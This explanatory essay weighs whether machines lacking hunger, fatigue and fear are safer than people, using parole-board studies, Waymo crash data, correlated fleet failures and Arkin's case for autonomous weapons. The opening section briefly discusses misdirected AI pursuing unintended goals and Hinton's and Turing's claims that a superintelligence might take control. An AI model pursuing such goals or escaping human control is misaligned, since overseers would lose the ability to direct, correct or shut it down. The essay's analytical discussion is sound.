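# Are Machines Without Hunger, Fatigue or Fear of Injury Safer or More Dangerous?

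## What bodily weaknesses do machines lack, and what do they depend on instead?

People get hungry and tired, feel pain when injured, fear danger, and eventually die. Machines have none of these weaknesses, or only loose equivalents. Some writers on technology expect this to make machines steadier than people and therefore safer. Others answer that hunger, tiredness and fear also limit the damage one person can do, so a machine without them could do much more harm if it had a fault or a wrong goal.

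In the abstract of his 2023 lecture *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton wrote that digital intelligences are immortal and did not evolve, which should make them "less susceptible to religion and wars". He added that if a digital super-intelligence (a system far more capable than any person) ever wanted to take control, "it is unlikely that we could stop it". Both claims can be true, because a machine could start trouble less often than people do and still be far harder to stop. The abstract offers no evidence for either claim, and the first makes the large assumption that religion and war come from mortality and evolution, and would not also arise from competition for things that machines need.

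### Machines that act on their own

An autonomous system is a machine that chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. Autonomy comes in degrees. In *Autonomous Military Robotics*, a study for the US Navy, Lin, Bekey and Abney (2008) define it as the capacity to operate in the real world without external control for extended periods once switched on, "at least in some areas of operation". Because of that last qualification, they count the Predator drone, which a pilot flies remotely, as a robot to the extent that it makes some decisions itself, such as navigation, but exclude a child's remote-controlled toy car because the child controls every movement.

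An AI agent is a program that works on a task over many steps and can use tools such as a web browser. It is built on a language model, which is software that learns from large amounts of text to perform tasks with language. The definition is not settled, and *Agentic AI* (2026), from the French data protection authority CNIL, notes that a single OECD report listed around ten. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for systems that work with "little to no human oversight". The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* requires only "a degree of autonomy", and reserves "agentic AI" for groups of agents that split up a task and work on it together for longer periods. Grouping agents matters for safety because one agent can pass its mistake to another as an instruction.

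A misdirected machine works as built but pursues something its makers or users did not intend, so an engineer will not find a broken part. Bengio and colleagues describe two ways this happens. In goal misspecification, the developer writes down an objective that only approximates the real aim. For example, a security firm that wants fewer break-ins but scores its software on how few alarms it raises may well get software that stays silent during break-ins. In goal misgeneralisation, the system learns a goal that fits its training data but applies it wrongly in new conditions. Software trained only on scenes of burglars in a warehouse at night might learn to treat every moving person as a burglar, including the cleaners. Neither case requires ill will in the machine. A thief who takes over a guard robot presents a separate problem, because the robot then does exactly what its user wants.

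### What each weakness costs, and what it prevents

A bodily weakness is a limit that comes from having a living body. Each one causes errors but also prevents or limits some harm.

| Weakness | Errors it causes in people | Harm it prevents or limits | Nearest counterpart in a machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunger | Poor concentration, bad temper, theft when food runs short | People have to break off to eat, and an armed band without supplies goes home | Electricity or fuel |
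| Fatigue | Missed signals, slow reactions, sleep on watch | Nobody can keep up an attack, or repeat a mistake, around the clock | Battery charge, overheating, a computing budget (the processing its owner pays for) |
| Injury and pain | Distraction, flinching, unfinished work | Pain teaches caution, and the prospect of injury makes people back off | Worn or broken hardware, sensors that report damage |
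| Fear and anger | Panic, overreaction, revenge | Fear deters reckless acts and gives punishment its force; anger at cruelty can make people refuse to join in | Nothing close; at most, fixed limits that a designer writes in |
| Ageing and death | Failing judgement, skills that vanish with their owner | Every tyrant's rule ends, and fixed ideas lose their holders | Wear, lack of maintenance, software that newer computers cannot run |
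| Having only one body | Nobody can watch two doors at once | One person does harm in one place, and one arrest ends it | The computers and network access available for running copies |

Lin and colleagues argue for military robots on the grounds that they are immune to sleep deprivation and low morale, and have none of the adrenaline and stress that lead soldiers to overreact or commit atrocities. They use the US Department of Defense's phrase "dull, dirty, and dangerous" for the jobs that suit robots, such as reconnaissance missions that outlast human endurance and sampling after a nuclear or biochemical attack. Bomb disposal is the clearest example. According to news reports they cite, the United States had sent more than 5,000 robots to Iraq and Afghanistan, which had neutralised 10,000 improvised bombs by 2007. When a bomb destroys a robot, the army loses only equipment, so it is hard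 to justify sending a person instead.

The harms that weakness prevents are much harder to count, because police don't record the assaults that people were too exhausted to commit. These harms do appear in arguments, though sometimes they aren't described that way. One worry that Lin and colleagues raise alongside the benefits is that governments may enter wars more readily when fewer of their own soldiers' lives are at stake. On this view, soldiers' vulnerability helps restrain governments from going to war, and robots that spare soldiers weaken that restraint.

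Some bodily weaknesses have only rough counterparts in machines. Hunger, for instance, makes an animal seek food and fades once the animal has eaten. A battery-powered machine has a similar need to recharge, but a full charge does not end its task.

### Software that outlives its hardware

Death and having only one body are the weaknesses that machines escape most completely, because a digital program is separate from the computer that runs it. A language model stores what it has learned in its weights, a very long list of numbers that training adjusts, and anyone with that list and a suitable computer can run exactly the same model. Hinton calls such a model immortal. If its computer is destroyed, the model can run on another one, provided somebody kept a copy of the weights.

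Hinton contrasts this with what he calls mortal computation. An engineer could give up the separation between program and computer, and build a learning machine out of very low-power analog parts, which compute with continuously varying quantities such as voltages. The machine would learn to exploit the quirks of its own circuits. Its learned settings would be of little use in any other machine, because no two have quite the same quirks, and its knowledge would be lost when the hardware failed. What a brain has learned is lost in the same way. A younger machine could still learn from an older one by mimicking its outputs, but Hinton describes this kind of education as "a slow and painful process". Ororbia and Friston (2023), in *Mortal Computation*, a long review of computing modelled on living things, make the same distinction. In their account, a mortal program cannot leave its physical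 medium, and its knowledge and behaviour cease to exist when the medium fails.

Copying has a further effect, on learning. Hinton describes thousands of identical agents that each study a different dataset and then pool the results by averaging their weight changes. In symbols, suppose that *n* copies start from the same weights *w*, and that the data given to copy *i* would shift those weights by Δᵢ. Every copy then moves to

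*w* + (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ) / *n*

and each of them has gained something from all *n* datasets after reading only one. The trick works because the copies are identical, so that a given number in the list plays the same role in each. Two people who have read different books can only talk about them. Errors travel by the same route, however, and a flaw in the shared weights is a flaw in every copy.

The idea is much older than language models. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk on the BBC radio programme *The '51 Society*, Turing (1951) said that thinking machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by conversing with each other. He concluded that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage. That conclusion does not follow from these advantages alone, because outlasting and out-thinking people would give machines the means to take control but not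 a motive.

### What a machine cannot do without

"Immortal" is also a strong word for machines that depend on hardware, power and people. A model's stored weights do nothing until someone runs them on a compatible computer. A robot's motors and joints wear out no matter how many copies of its software exist.

Engineers cannot eliminate a machine's need for energy. Ororbia and Friston start from Landauer's principle, a result in physics which holds that erasing one bit of information takes at least *k*T ln 2 of energy, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and T is the computer's temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, and actual computers use vastly more. Much of the excess goes into moving data. Ororbia and Friston report that moving data between a separate memory chip and the processor takes nearly 100 times as much power as doing the arithmetic on them. They also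 report that training GPT-3, a 2020 language model that is small by present standards, took 1,287 megawatt hours. A person who eats 2,400 kilocalories a day takes in about one megawatt hour a year, so the training run used as much energy as a person eats in more than 1,200 years.

Machines need a lot of electricity, much as people need food, but a shortage affects them differently. A hungry person gets slower and more irritable over many hours, and colleagues notice, whereas a computer on mains power tends to work at full quality until the supply fails and then stops. This dependence also lets people stop a machine by cutting its power, at least if it has no second supply.

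Machines can also be weak in judgement. A commentary from RUSI, a British defence research institute, calls machines "much more fragile than humans" because they cannot improvise, notice a problem by themselves, or recognise an obviously harmful or contradictory order without very specific instructions. This describes machines that follow fixed rules fairly, but it suits current AI agents less well, given that Bengio and colleagues include adaptive behaviour in their definition of an agent. Much of the criticism still applies to agents, though, because of what Bengio and colleagues call out-of-distribution failure, where a system breaks down on inputs or surroundings that its training never included. For example, a human night guard who has never seen a warehouse flood will know that water on the floor is a problem, but a machine whose training included no floods may not.

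### Four parts of risk

Bengio and colleagues define risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of a harm. The definition is standard, but it is too coarse for comparing people with machines, because having a body also affects how widely a failure spreads and how long it goes on. It helps to ask about four things:

- how often something goes wrong;
- how bad it is when it does;
- how many units fail at once;
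- whether people can stop it.

How far a failure spreads and how long it lasts should be kept separate from severity, because removing a bodily weakness can increase one of the three while reducing another. They could also be counted as part of severity, since a failure that spreads or lasts longer does more damage.

Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs* explains that the car safety standard ISO 26262 grades a hazard separately on its severity, the probability of exposure to it and its controllability, which runs from "controllable in general" to "difficult to control or uncontrollable". Controllability means control by the driver, not by the car's electronics, so it fits awkwardly with a driverless car. For AI, the equivalent failure is loss of control. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes the European Union's Code of Practice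 for general-purpose AI, which describes this as people losing the ability to reliably "direct, modify, or shut down a model".

Suppose a firm guards 1,000 warehouses at night with one person in each, and each guard falls asleep on one night in a hundred, independently of the others. On an average night, ten warehouses go unwatched. The chance that all 1,000 guards fall asleep on the same night is 0.01 to the power of 1,000, which is effectively zero.

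The firm now replaces the guards with a machine that never sleeps, made up of cameras, a patrol robot, and software that locks doors and calls the police. Every site runs the same software. Suppose a hidden fault in it disables the cameras one night in a thousand. The average number of unwatched warehouses falls from ten a night to one, but when the fault occurs, all 1,000 are unwatched at once. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. A thousand break-ins across a country would overwhelm police forces that can cope with ten, and a thief who learns of the fault in advance can choose when to break in.

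Suppose instead that the software is misdirected, treats the cleaners as intruders and locks them in. A human guard who made that mistake would reconsider on hearing them shout, or at worst would go home at six in the morning. The software works no shifts, so it keeps the doors locked until somebody with authority over it intervenes. If this happens at three in the morning, that person is probably asleep and the cleaners may have to wait.

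Machines sometimes compare well with human guards. A frightened guard with a gun may shoot a cleaner, but a system that can only lock doors and make calls cannot. An engineer at head office may be able to halt all 1,000 machines with one command, whereas nobody can wake 1,000 sleeping guards that way. But the command depends on a network and the cameras need electricity, so a burglar who could not get past an alert guard may be able to get past the machine by cutting a cable.

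## Do machines that never tire or go hungry make fewer mistakes than people?

The example of guards who fall asleep one night in a hundred was invented, but researchers have measured how real people perform when they are tired or have not eaten. Driverless cars have also now covered enough miles to be compared fairly with human drivers. The best-documented fleet crashes much less often than people do in the same cities. It is harder to establish how much of that advantage comes from having no body, and a low average crash rate can hide failures that affect many cars on the same day.

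### Hungry judges and drowsy drivers

The best-known evidence on hunger and judgement comes from parole hearings in Israel. *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) covers 1,112 rulings that eight judges made over 50 days. The judges sat on two parole boards that handled about 40% of the country's parole requests. Each judge heard 14 to 35 cases a day, at about six minutes a case, and stopped for a late-morning snack and for lunch. The judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of the day and again after each meal. The share then fell almost to zero by the next break.

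Danziger and colleagues suspected that deciding many cases mentally depletes a judge, who then falls back on the easiest answer, which is to leave the prisoner where he is. Refusing does seem to have been easier, since refusals took 5.2 minutes on average and grants 7.4. But every break gave the judges both a meal and a rest, so the study cannot show which they needed. Danziger and colleagues admit this, although their result has become famous as the "hungry judge" effect.

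The conclusion also depends on cases coming up in a random order. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011), in *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions*, examined 227 further decisions, interviewed people who took part in the hearings, and concluded that the order was not random. Prisoners without a lawyer usually went last in a session, and they win parole less often anyway. Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline remained after they accounted for whether prisoners had a lawyer, but they did not report whether it remained as steep.

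Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, simulated a judge who never tires and makes no errors, but who avoids starting a case that looks too long to finish before the break. Because grants take longer than refusals, this judge pushes many of the likely grants into the next session. With five minutes left, only 12% of the cases that would end in a grant could be finished in time, compared with 46% of those that would end in a refusal. Even without hunger, the simulated judge's rate of grants fell towards zero before each break and jumped after it, much as in the real data.

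The simulation assumes that judges can guess how long the next case will take, but Danziger and colleagues say the judges knew nothing about upcoming cases. When Glöckner removed this assumption, the fall shrank to roughly 15%, and it appeared only because he had trimmed the simulated data as the original study had trimmed its own. So planning could explain the whole pattern if the judges had some idea of what was coming, but only a small part of it if they had none.

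The size of the effect is suspicious too. Psychologists often express an effect as the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread between individuals, and call 0.8 large. Glöckner calculated that the parole effect is 1.96. When 23 laboratories tested mental depletion on 2,142 people, they found an effect of 0.04, which is indistinguishable from zero. Nautilus' *Impossibly Hungry Judges* concludes that no psychological mechanism could produce such a large effect and that psychologists should stop citing the finding. That goes a little far, because a laboratory task may tire people much less than a morning of parole hearings.

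In *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*, Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025), a team that includes two of the original authors, collected new data on Israeli parole decisions from 2005 to 2008 and found a "similar, though weaker" pattern. It held among prisoners with and without lawyers. They also tested several of Glöckner's predictions and found little sign that planning was the main cause. This is a discussion paper from a team with a stake in the answer, so it supports the effect without settling the dispute. *Quantifying the cost of decision fatigue* also reports that a run of decisions makes people decide worse, in this case a bank's credit officers. It avoids the argument about case order because the bank's computer system determined which officer handled each loan application and when.

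Hunger without a long run of decisions may not make judges harsher. *Ramadan fasting increases leniency in judges from Pakistan and India* (Mehmood, Seror and Chen, 2023) covers about half a million cases and 10,000 judges. Muslim judges acquitted more defendants during the fasting month, and higher courts reversed their rulings less often. According to The Vibes' *Judges fasting for Ramadan are more lenient*, acquittals rose by about 40%, and each additional hour without food or water made an acquittal 10% more likely. Non-Muslim judges showed no such rise. Ramadan is also a time of prayer and charity, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of hunger, but its results are hard to reconcile with the idea that hunger makes judges harsh.

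People use the parole study to argue for machines. Chatziathanasiou (2022), in *Beware the Lure of Narratives*, complains that writers on AI in law cite hungry judges to answer worries about biased software, although the effect of hunger on rulings is doubtful. Even if the effect were as large as Danziger and colleagues first reported, it would only show that judges are inconsistent. A program that gives the same answer before and after lunch may still be wrong. If it is biased, it will be unfair to the same kind of prisoner in every court that uses it, rather than to whoever happens to see a tired judge last.

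The evidence on fatigue is much firmer for driving, where researchers can observe it directly. In a 2018 study for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a US road-safety charity, researchers used in-car video to measure how much of the time drivers' eyes were closed in the minutes before about 700 crashes. They found drowsiness in a little under 10% of the crashes. Official US estimates, which rely on police reports, had put the figure at 1% or 2%, presumably because few drivers admit to nodding off and no roadside test can detect it afterwards. If a driver who never got drowsy avoided all of those crashes, the total would fall by about a tenth.

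### Fifty million miles without a driver

Cars make a better test than courts because a crash is more clearly a mistake than a harsh ruling is, and machines now do the same work as people on the same streets. Waymo runs driverless taxis in several US cities. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared its crashes from 2021 to 2024 with those of human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. The study was done for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US car insurers fund. Over those years, Waymo's cars covered about 50 million miles with nobody at the wheel, and people drove about 222 billion miles in the same areas.

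Deciding what to count as a crash was difficult. Until 2025, US regulators made driverless-car companies report almost any contact, including a car scraping its underside on the way into a parking lot, while people report less than half of their crashes to the police. Teoh and colleagues therefore read the companies' written account of each incident and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it. They started with 1,692 records from Waymo and its competitors, which covered 977 separate incidents. After they removed incidents on private land, incidents in which a person was driving, and events that were not really crashes, 736 remained. They judged that 159 of these would have led to a police report, and driverless Waymo cars accounted for 64 of those.

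Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for people doing the same work, a rate 68% lower. Crashes that injured someone were 81% less frequent. Chance is unlikely to explain the 68% difference, since the statistical margin of error runs from about 60% to 75%.

A more serious doubt is whether Teoh and colleagues read the crash accounts correctly. Company reports mentioned police involvement in 16% of the 577 crashes they set aside as too minor, or about 90. But the reports mentioned no police in nearly a third of the crashes the researchers felt sure about including, and the researchers counted every doubtful case against the cars. If they had instead counted all crashes with police involvement and no others, the total for all companies would have risen from 159 to about 180. If Waymo's share rose in proportion, its cars would still have crashed about 64% less often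 than people.

The results differed between cities. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, or 4% according to the study's press release, IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The Austin figure means very little because it rests on two crashes in about 555,000 miles, a distance over which human drivers would have had 1.9. With one fewer crash, Waymo's rate there would have been 48% lower than the human rate.

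The injury figure partly reflects that there were fewer people to injure. A human-driven car always has at least one person in it, but 31 of the 64 Waymo cars were empty when they crashed. Of those 31 crashes, 25 caused only property damage, compared with 18 of the 33 crashes in which the Waymo car had passengers. Having nobody in the car to injure is a benefit, but it isn't evidence of better driving. The overall figure of 68% avoids this problem because it includes crashes in which nobody was hurt.

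### Waymo's own figures

Waymo publishes its own comparison with human drivers. Its figures cover 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026, whereas the data IIHS had in July 2026 ended in 2024. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than people would have had over the same distance, 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag went off, and 95% fewer that killed or seriously injured someone. An airbag goes off whether or not anyone is in the car, so the objection about empty cars mostly doesn't apply to the airbag figure.

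Waymo takes its own crashes from the reports it must file with regulators, and it lets others download the data to check the results. Estimating the crash rate for human drivers involves more choices. Waymo starts with police records and raises the number of injury crashes to allow for the 32% that people never report. It then gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because busy central streets have more crashes per mile than quiet suburbs.

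| City | Driverless miles, 2021–2024 | Police-reportable crashes, compared with people (Teoh and colleagues) | Injury crashes to June 2026, compared with people (Waymo) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 million | 76% fewer | 71% fewer |
| San Francisco | 16.0 million | 35% fewer | 90% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 million | 71% fewer | 65% fewer |
| Austin | 0.6 million | 3% more | 84% fewer |
| All cities | 50.0 million | 68% fewer | 82% fewer (includes Atlanta) |

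San Francisco is Waymo's second-worst city in Teoh and colleagues' comparison and its best in Waymo's own, mostly because the two use different human benchmarks. Teoh and colleagues put the human rate in the San Francisco area at 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo puts it at 6.71. In Phoenix and Los Angeles, the two benchmarks differ by almost exactly the allowance for unreported crashes. In San Francisco, the same allowance would raise 1.27 only to about 1.9, less than a third of Waymo's figure.

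The rest probably comes from geography. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo's cars drove mostly in the crowded city itself, so their comparison was biased against Waymo. Waymo's adjustment corrects for this but relies on a model of how risk varies from street to street. As a rough check, without that adjustment Waymo's rate is 0.67, against 1.9 for people in San Francisco. That is about 64% fewer injury crashes, still a large advantage.

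Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University and a long-standing critic of the industry's safety claims, has argued that figures like these cannot show that driverless cars save lives, because fatal crashes are too rare. The IIHS data support his argument for the early years. Human drivers in the study had one fatal crash for about every 45 million miles, so people driving Waymo's 50 million miles would have had about one. Waymo had none, but a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had about a one-in-three chance of the same result. Waymo says it still has too few miles to compare deaths separately, and its 95% figure combines them with serious injuries, which are more common.

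Koopman also objects to relying on averages at all. A fleet could crash less often than people overall while putting children or cyclists at greater risk, or while doing things that a court would find negligent in a human driver. The evidence on cyclists has improved. The IIHS study found no advantage for Waymo, based on only three crashes, while the company's later figures show nine crashes that injured a cyclist where people would have had 65. The point about negligence is harder to answer with crash counts, because a driver who ignores a stopped school bus has done something wrong even if no child is crossing.

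### How much of the gap comes from never getting tired?

In the IIHS press release, the institute's president, David Harkey, contrasted Waymo's cars with people, who sometimes drive impaired, sleepy or distracted. Drowsiness can't explain much of the difference. If it plays a part in about 10% of crashes, removing it would cut crashes by about 10% at most, and Waymo's cars had 68% fewer. Hunger probably explains even less. Most of the difference must come from drinking, distraction and bad driving by people who are wide awake, or from advantages unrelated to the body.

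Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did. Waymo's cars were also hit from behind 40% less often, though that difference could be chance. This is what one would expect if constant attention prevented many crashes, since a driver who always watches the road can avoid hitting the car in front but can do little about the car behind. But the figures fit caution equally well, because Waymo's software also keeps its distance, and even an alert person can hit the car in front by following too closely.

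Waymo designs its software to drive cautiously, something human drivers can also choose to do. The company says that its software follows speed limits and that it requires passengers to wear seat belts. In one study, Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. When the software replaced the driver who initiated the crash, it avoided all of the crashes, in good part because it obeyed traffic law, as a human driver could. When it replaced the other driver, who had to react to the first driver's mistake, it avoided 82%.

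Waymo's cars also have sensors that cover every direction at once, whereas a person has one pair of eyes and blind spots. Having only one viewpoint is arguably a bodily limit, but it differs from fatigue, and engineers can reduce it by putting the same sensors in a car that a person drives. Waymo's cars are also fairly new, though this seems to matter less. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than people who drove recent models.

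Routes probably matter more than the age of the car. The IIHS comparison leaves out freeways, because Waymo's driverless cars did not use them at the time, and none of the cities gets much snow. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with about 8% of human crashes. Waymo may have driven more on slow streets, where a mistake does less harm. The company's published mileage does not separate fast roads from slow ones, so nobody can check this.

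In 2022, Waymo's engineers made the most direct attempt to separate the effect of alertness from other factors. They built a computer model of an ideal human driver, called NIEON ("non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict"), who is never drunk, drowsy or looking at a phone but still takes a normal human time to react. They tested both the model and Waymo's software in a small set of reconstructed fatal crashes, in the position of the driver who had to respond to someone else's error. The ideal human avoided 62.5% of the crashes and cut the risk of serious injury by 84%, while Waymo's software avoided 75% and cut the risk by 93%.

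On those numbers, staying alert provides most of the benefit. The ideal human, with ordinary eyes and reflexes, reduced injury risk by 84%, compared with 93% for the machine. But the engineers chose fatal crashes, which will include many drivers who were impaired or looking away, so the sample exaggerates the benefit of alertness in everyday traffic. The software is also four years out of date, and Waymo tested its own product. The simulation also can't show how often an ideal human would crash on real roads. Waymo says it cannot calculate that rate because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that condition.

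The NIEON result is compatible with the small figure for drowsiness, because being alert involves much more than being rested. A rested driver who looks down at a message also stops watching the road. Distraction isn't a bodily weakness in the way that fatigue is, though it comes from having limited attention and many things competing for it. If distraction is counted along with fatigue, the absence of these lapses may well explain a large part of Waymo's advantage. Fatigue alone explains a small part, and no published study divides up the rest.

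A machine that never tires can still drive badly. In October 2023, a driverless car run by Cruise, a competitor owned by General Motors, dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Cruise stopped driverless operations that month. Teoh and colleagues could not calculate a crash rate for Cruise because the company did not publish its mileage, so their 68% figure covers only one company's driverless cars.

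Adding a machine can make human fatigue worse. Many ordinary cars now steer and brake by themselves while the driver supervises, and IIHS warns that the monotony of supervising makes drivers tired and less attentive. A person who would have stayed awake while driving may fall asleep while supervising. Waymo avoids this by having no driver, but it still employs people who can send a car extra information when it encounters something confusing. Those people get tired and can run out of time.

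Driverless cars don't tire, so they can stay on the road for most of the day and night. Crash rates per mile don't account for the extra miles this allows. Waymo's cars have 82% fewer injury crashes per mile, so they would have to drive more than five times as far as the people they replaced to have as many. That seems unlikely for taxis. But Teoh and colleagues note that robotaxis could add to total traffic, which could reduce or even reverse the benefit to the public.

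### One driver in thousands of cars

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across a large part of the city. Waymo's cars began to stop at junctions and stay there, blocking other traffic, and the company suspended its service. Human drivers mostly edged across the dark junctions.

Waymo explained a few days later that its software already treated a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, where cars take turns. The cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. But sometimes a car first sent a remote worker a request to confirm that it was safe to go. This had worked well enough when single lights failed. During the blackout the cars sent so many requests at once that the workers fell behind, and each car waited where it was for an answer.

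No car broke down, and stopping when in doubt is often the safest thing a single car can do. The trouble arose because many cars followed the same rule on the same evening and depended on the same small group of people. This is a common-cause failure, like the hidden camera fault that left every warehouse unwatched. Such failures barely show up in crash statistics, because a car can block a fire engine without hitting anything.

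Software faults can be shared in the same way. In the autumn of 2025, Austin's school district reported that Waymo's cars had passed stopped school buses at least 19 times since the start of term, although drivers in Texas must wait while children get on and off. Waymo responded by recalling about 3,000 cars. For software, a recall usually means that the company sends every car an update. Other fleet-wide recalls dealt with flooded roads and construction zones on freeways.

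Defenders of driverless cars answer that one repair can fix a fault in every car that shares it. When Waymo's engineers correct the software, thousands of cars improve overnight and keep the correction. A person who learns to stop for school buses improves only their own driving, and new teenage drivers have to learn the same lesson each year. Over several years this difference could matter more than the shared faults, because a fleet's crash rate can fall with each update while people's crash rates change slowly.

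The argument holds only if the repair works. The Austin school district reported that some of the violations took place after Waymo had updated the software to prevent them. All the cars also share each update, so a mistake in it reaches every car as fast as a correction would. And each update slightly weakens the evidence from past driving. Waymo combines crashes from all its software versions, because dividing up the miles would leave too few for reliable statistics. Its 271.3 million miles therefore cover many software versions, and the newest accounts for only a small part of the total.

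When cars share one driver, people also have to respond differently to a single crash. After a human driver kills someone, the police may take away one licence, and nobody suggests that the city's other drivers should stop. Teoh and colleagues point out that the Cruise crash and a 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian were each enough to end a whole driverless programme. Ending a programme over one crash may be less of an overreaction than it looks, because if all the cars run the same software, a dangerous decision by one is evidence about the others.

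### What the average hides

Some arithmetic shows how much a shared fault can matter even when it leaves the average alone. Take a fleet of *n* = 3,800 cars, and suppose that each has a chance *p* = 0.001 of failing on a given day. The average number of failures is *np*, or 3.8 a day. If the cars fail independently, the variance, which measures how far the number strays from its average, is

*np*(1 − *p*) ≈ 3.8

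The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, or about 1.9. It measures how far a typical day falls from the average, so most days have between two and six failures. More than ten would occur on about one day in 500.

Now suppose that the cars share some of their software, so that a failure in one makes failures in the others slightly more likely. Statisticians measure such a link with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 when two cars fail independently and 1 when they always fail together. Each pair of cars now adds a little to the variance, and a fleet of 3,800 contains more than seven million pairs. The variance becomes

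*np*(1 − *p*) × [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]

With ρ = 0.01, a weak link, the bracket is about 39. The variance rises from 3.8 to about 148, and the standard deviation rises from 1.9 to about 12. The average stays at 3.8 because it does not depend on ρ.

Because the number of failures can't fall below zero, a standard deviation of 12 around an average of 3.8 means that most days have few or no failures and a few days have many. For example, there might be no failures on ten days out of eleven. On the eleventh, something that all the cars handle badly, such as a storm or a power cut, might give each car about a 1.1% chance of failing, and around 42 would fail. With the weak correlation, a company with enough staff to rescue ten cars a day would fall short every week or two, but it would almost never fall short if its cars failed independently.

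A larger fleet does not help when the cars' failures are correlated. If cars fail independently, good and bad luck average out, so a fleet ten times the size has only about three times the spread in the number of failures. With a correlation of 0.01, the spread grows almost in proportion to the fleet. The same arithmetic applies to other machines that share the same software, including copies of an AI agent.

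The value of 0.01 is only an illustration. Human drivers don't fail independently either, since ice, fog and New Year's Eve affect a whole city at once. But people respond to ice differently, and some stay at home, while cars with the same software respond in much the same way. A fleet's owner can lower the correlation by sending an update to a few hundred cars first and watching the results. A city can lower it by licensing several companies whose software has different faults.

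Whether the spread of failures over time matters depends on the kind of harm they cause. If each failure injures one person and has no effect on the others, 42 failures on one day and none on the next ten do about as much damage as 3.8 a day, so comparing averages is enough. The spread does matter when stopped cars block streets, because traffic can get around four of them, but 42 in the same district may keep an ambulance from getting through. Hospitals and tow trucks also have limited capacity, and a city that plans for an ordinary day will be short of both on the day 42 cars fail.

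A driverless car is more predictable for a passenger. It drives the same at four in the morning as at noon, and the passenger doesn't have to wonder whether the driver has slept. The passenger's own risk is 0.001 whether or not other cars fail on the same day. The people who run a city's streets can expect roughly the same number of crashes each week with human drivers, though they can't tell who will have them. If a single driverless fleet replaces those drivers, they can expect fewer crashes, but they also have to prepare for a day when many of the cars stop at once.

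## Would a weapon that feels no fear or anger cause less harm in war?

Driverless cars probably avoid many crashes because they never stop watching the road, but much of the harm in war is deliberate. Soldiers who hurt civilians may be exhausted, but they may also be frightened, furious about a friend's death, or following orders. Supporters of armed robots argue that a machine without fear or anger would commit fewer crimes than a soldier in the same battle.

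A weapon that feels no fear or anger could cause less harm in each battle and still lead to more deaths overall. A government that can fight without losing soldiers may fight more often, and a crisis may escalate further when machines take part in the decisions. Evidence about conduct in battle can't show whether either would happen.

The robots at issue are autonomous and pick their own targets, unlike a drone whose pilot decides when to fire.

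### Why a robot can afford to wait

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, made the best-known argument for weapons that feel no fear or anger in his 2010 paper *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*. His first point is that a robot doesn't need to protect itself. If someone steps out of a doorway holding a long object that could be a rifle or a pipe, a soldier who waits to find out may die. A commander can send a robot closer or have it wait until someone shoots at it.

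Some arithmetic shows how much this could matter. Let *p* be the chance that the person is about to shoot, *L* the cost of being shot, and *C* the cost of killing a civilian. Waiting has an expected cost of *pL*, and firing has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C*. Firing therefore looks better once

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

A soldier who values his own life at four times a stranger's will fire when he is more than 20% sure that the stranger is about to kill him. If losing a robot matters only a hundredth as much as killing a civilian, the threshold for firing rises to about 99%.

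These values are invented, but the formula also shows when the advantage disappears. If the robot is guarding a convoy of soldiers, their lives are at stake and *L* is large again. The army that programs the robot also sets *C*. If it cares little about civilians, it can make *C* close to zero, and the robot will fire at almost anyone.

Arkin also argues that engineers can build robots without the anger, frustration and panic that cloud soldiers' judgement. He thinks robots can avoid "scenario fulfilment" too, in which people under stress make new information fit what they already expect. His example is the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people on board. Crew members reported that the plane was descending towards them, although the ship's computer showed it climbing.

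The remaining advantages on Arkin's list come from equipment. Robots can have better sensors and combine information from more sources, and they could report crimes by human soldiers in the same unit. He argues only that robots could behave better than soldiers, not that they would behave perfectly.

### What troops in Iraq told the US Army

To show how soldiers behave, Arkin relies on a 2006 report from the US Army Surgeon General's office on soldiers and marines in Iraq. By his account, about 10% of them said they had mistreated noncombatants, which meant unnecessarily hitting or kicking someone or damaging property. Well over a third would allow torture to save a comrade or get important information about insurgents, and 17% agreed that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents. Just under 10% said their unit changed the rules of engagement to accomplish a mission.

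| Answer | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that troops should treat noncombatants with dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Did not agree that they would report a comrade who injured or killed an innocent noncombatant | 45% | 60% |
| Would report a comrade for needlessly damaging private property | 43% | 30% |
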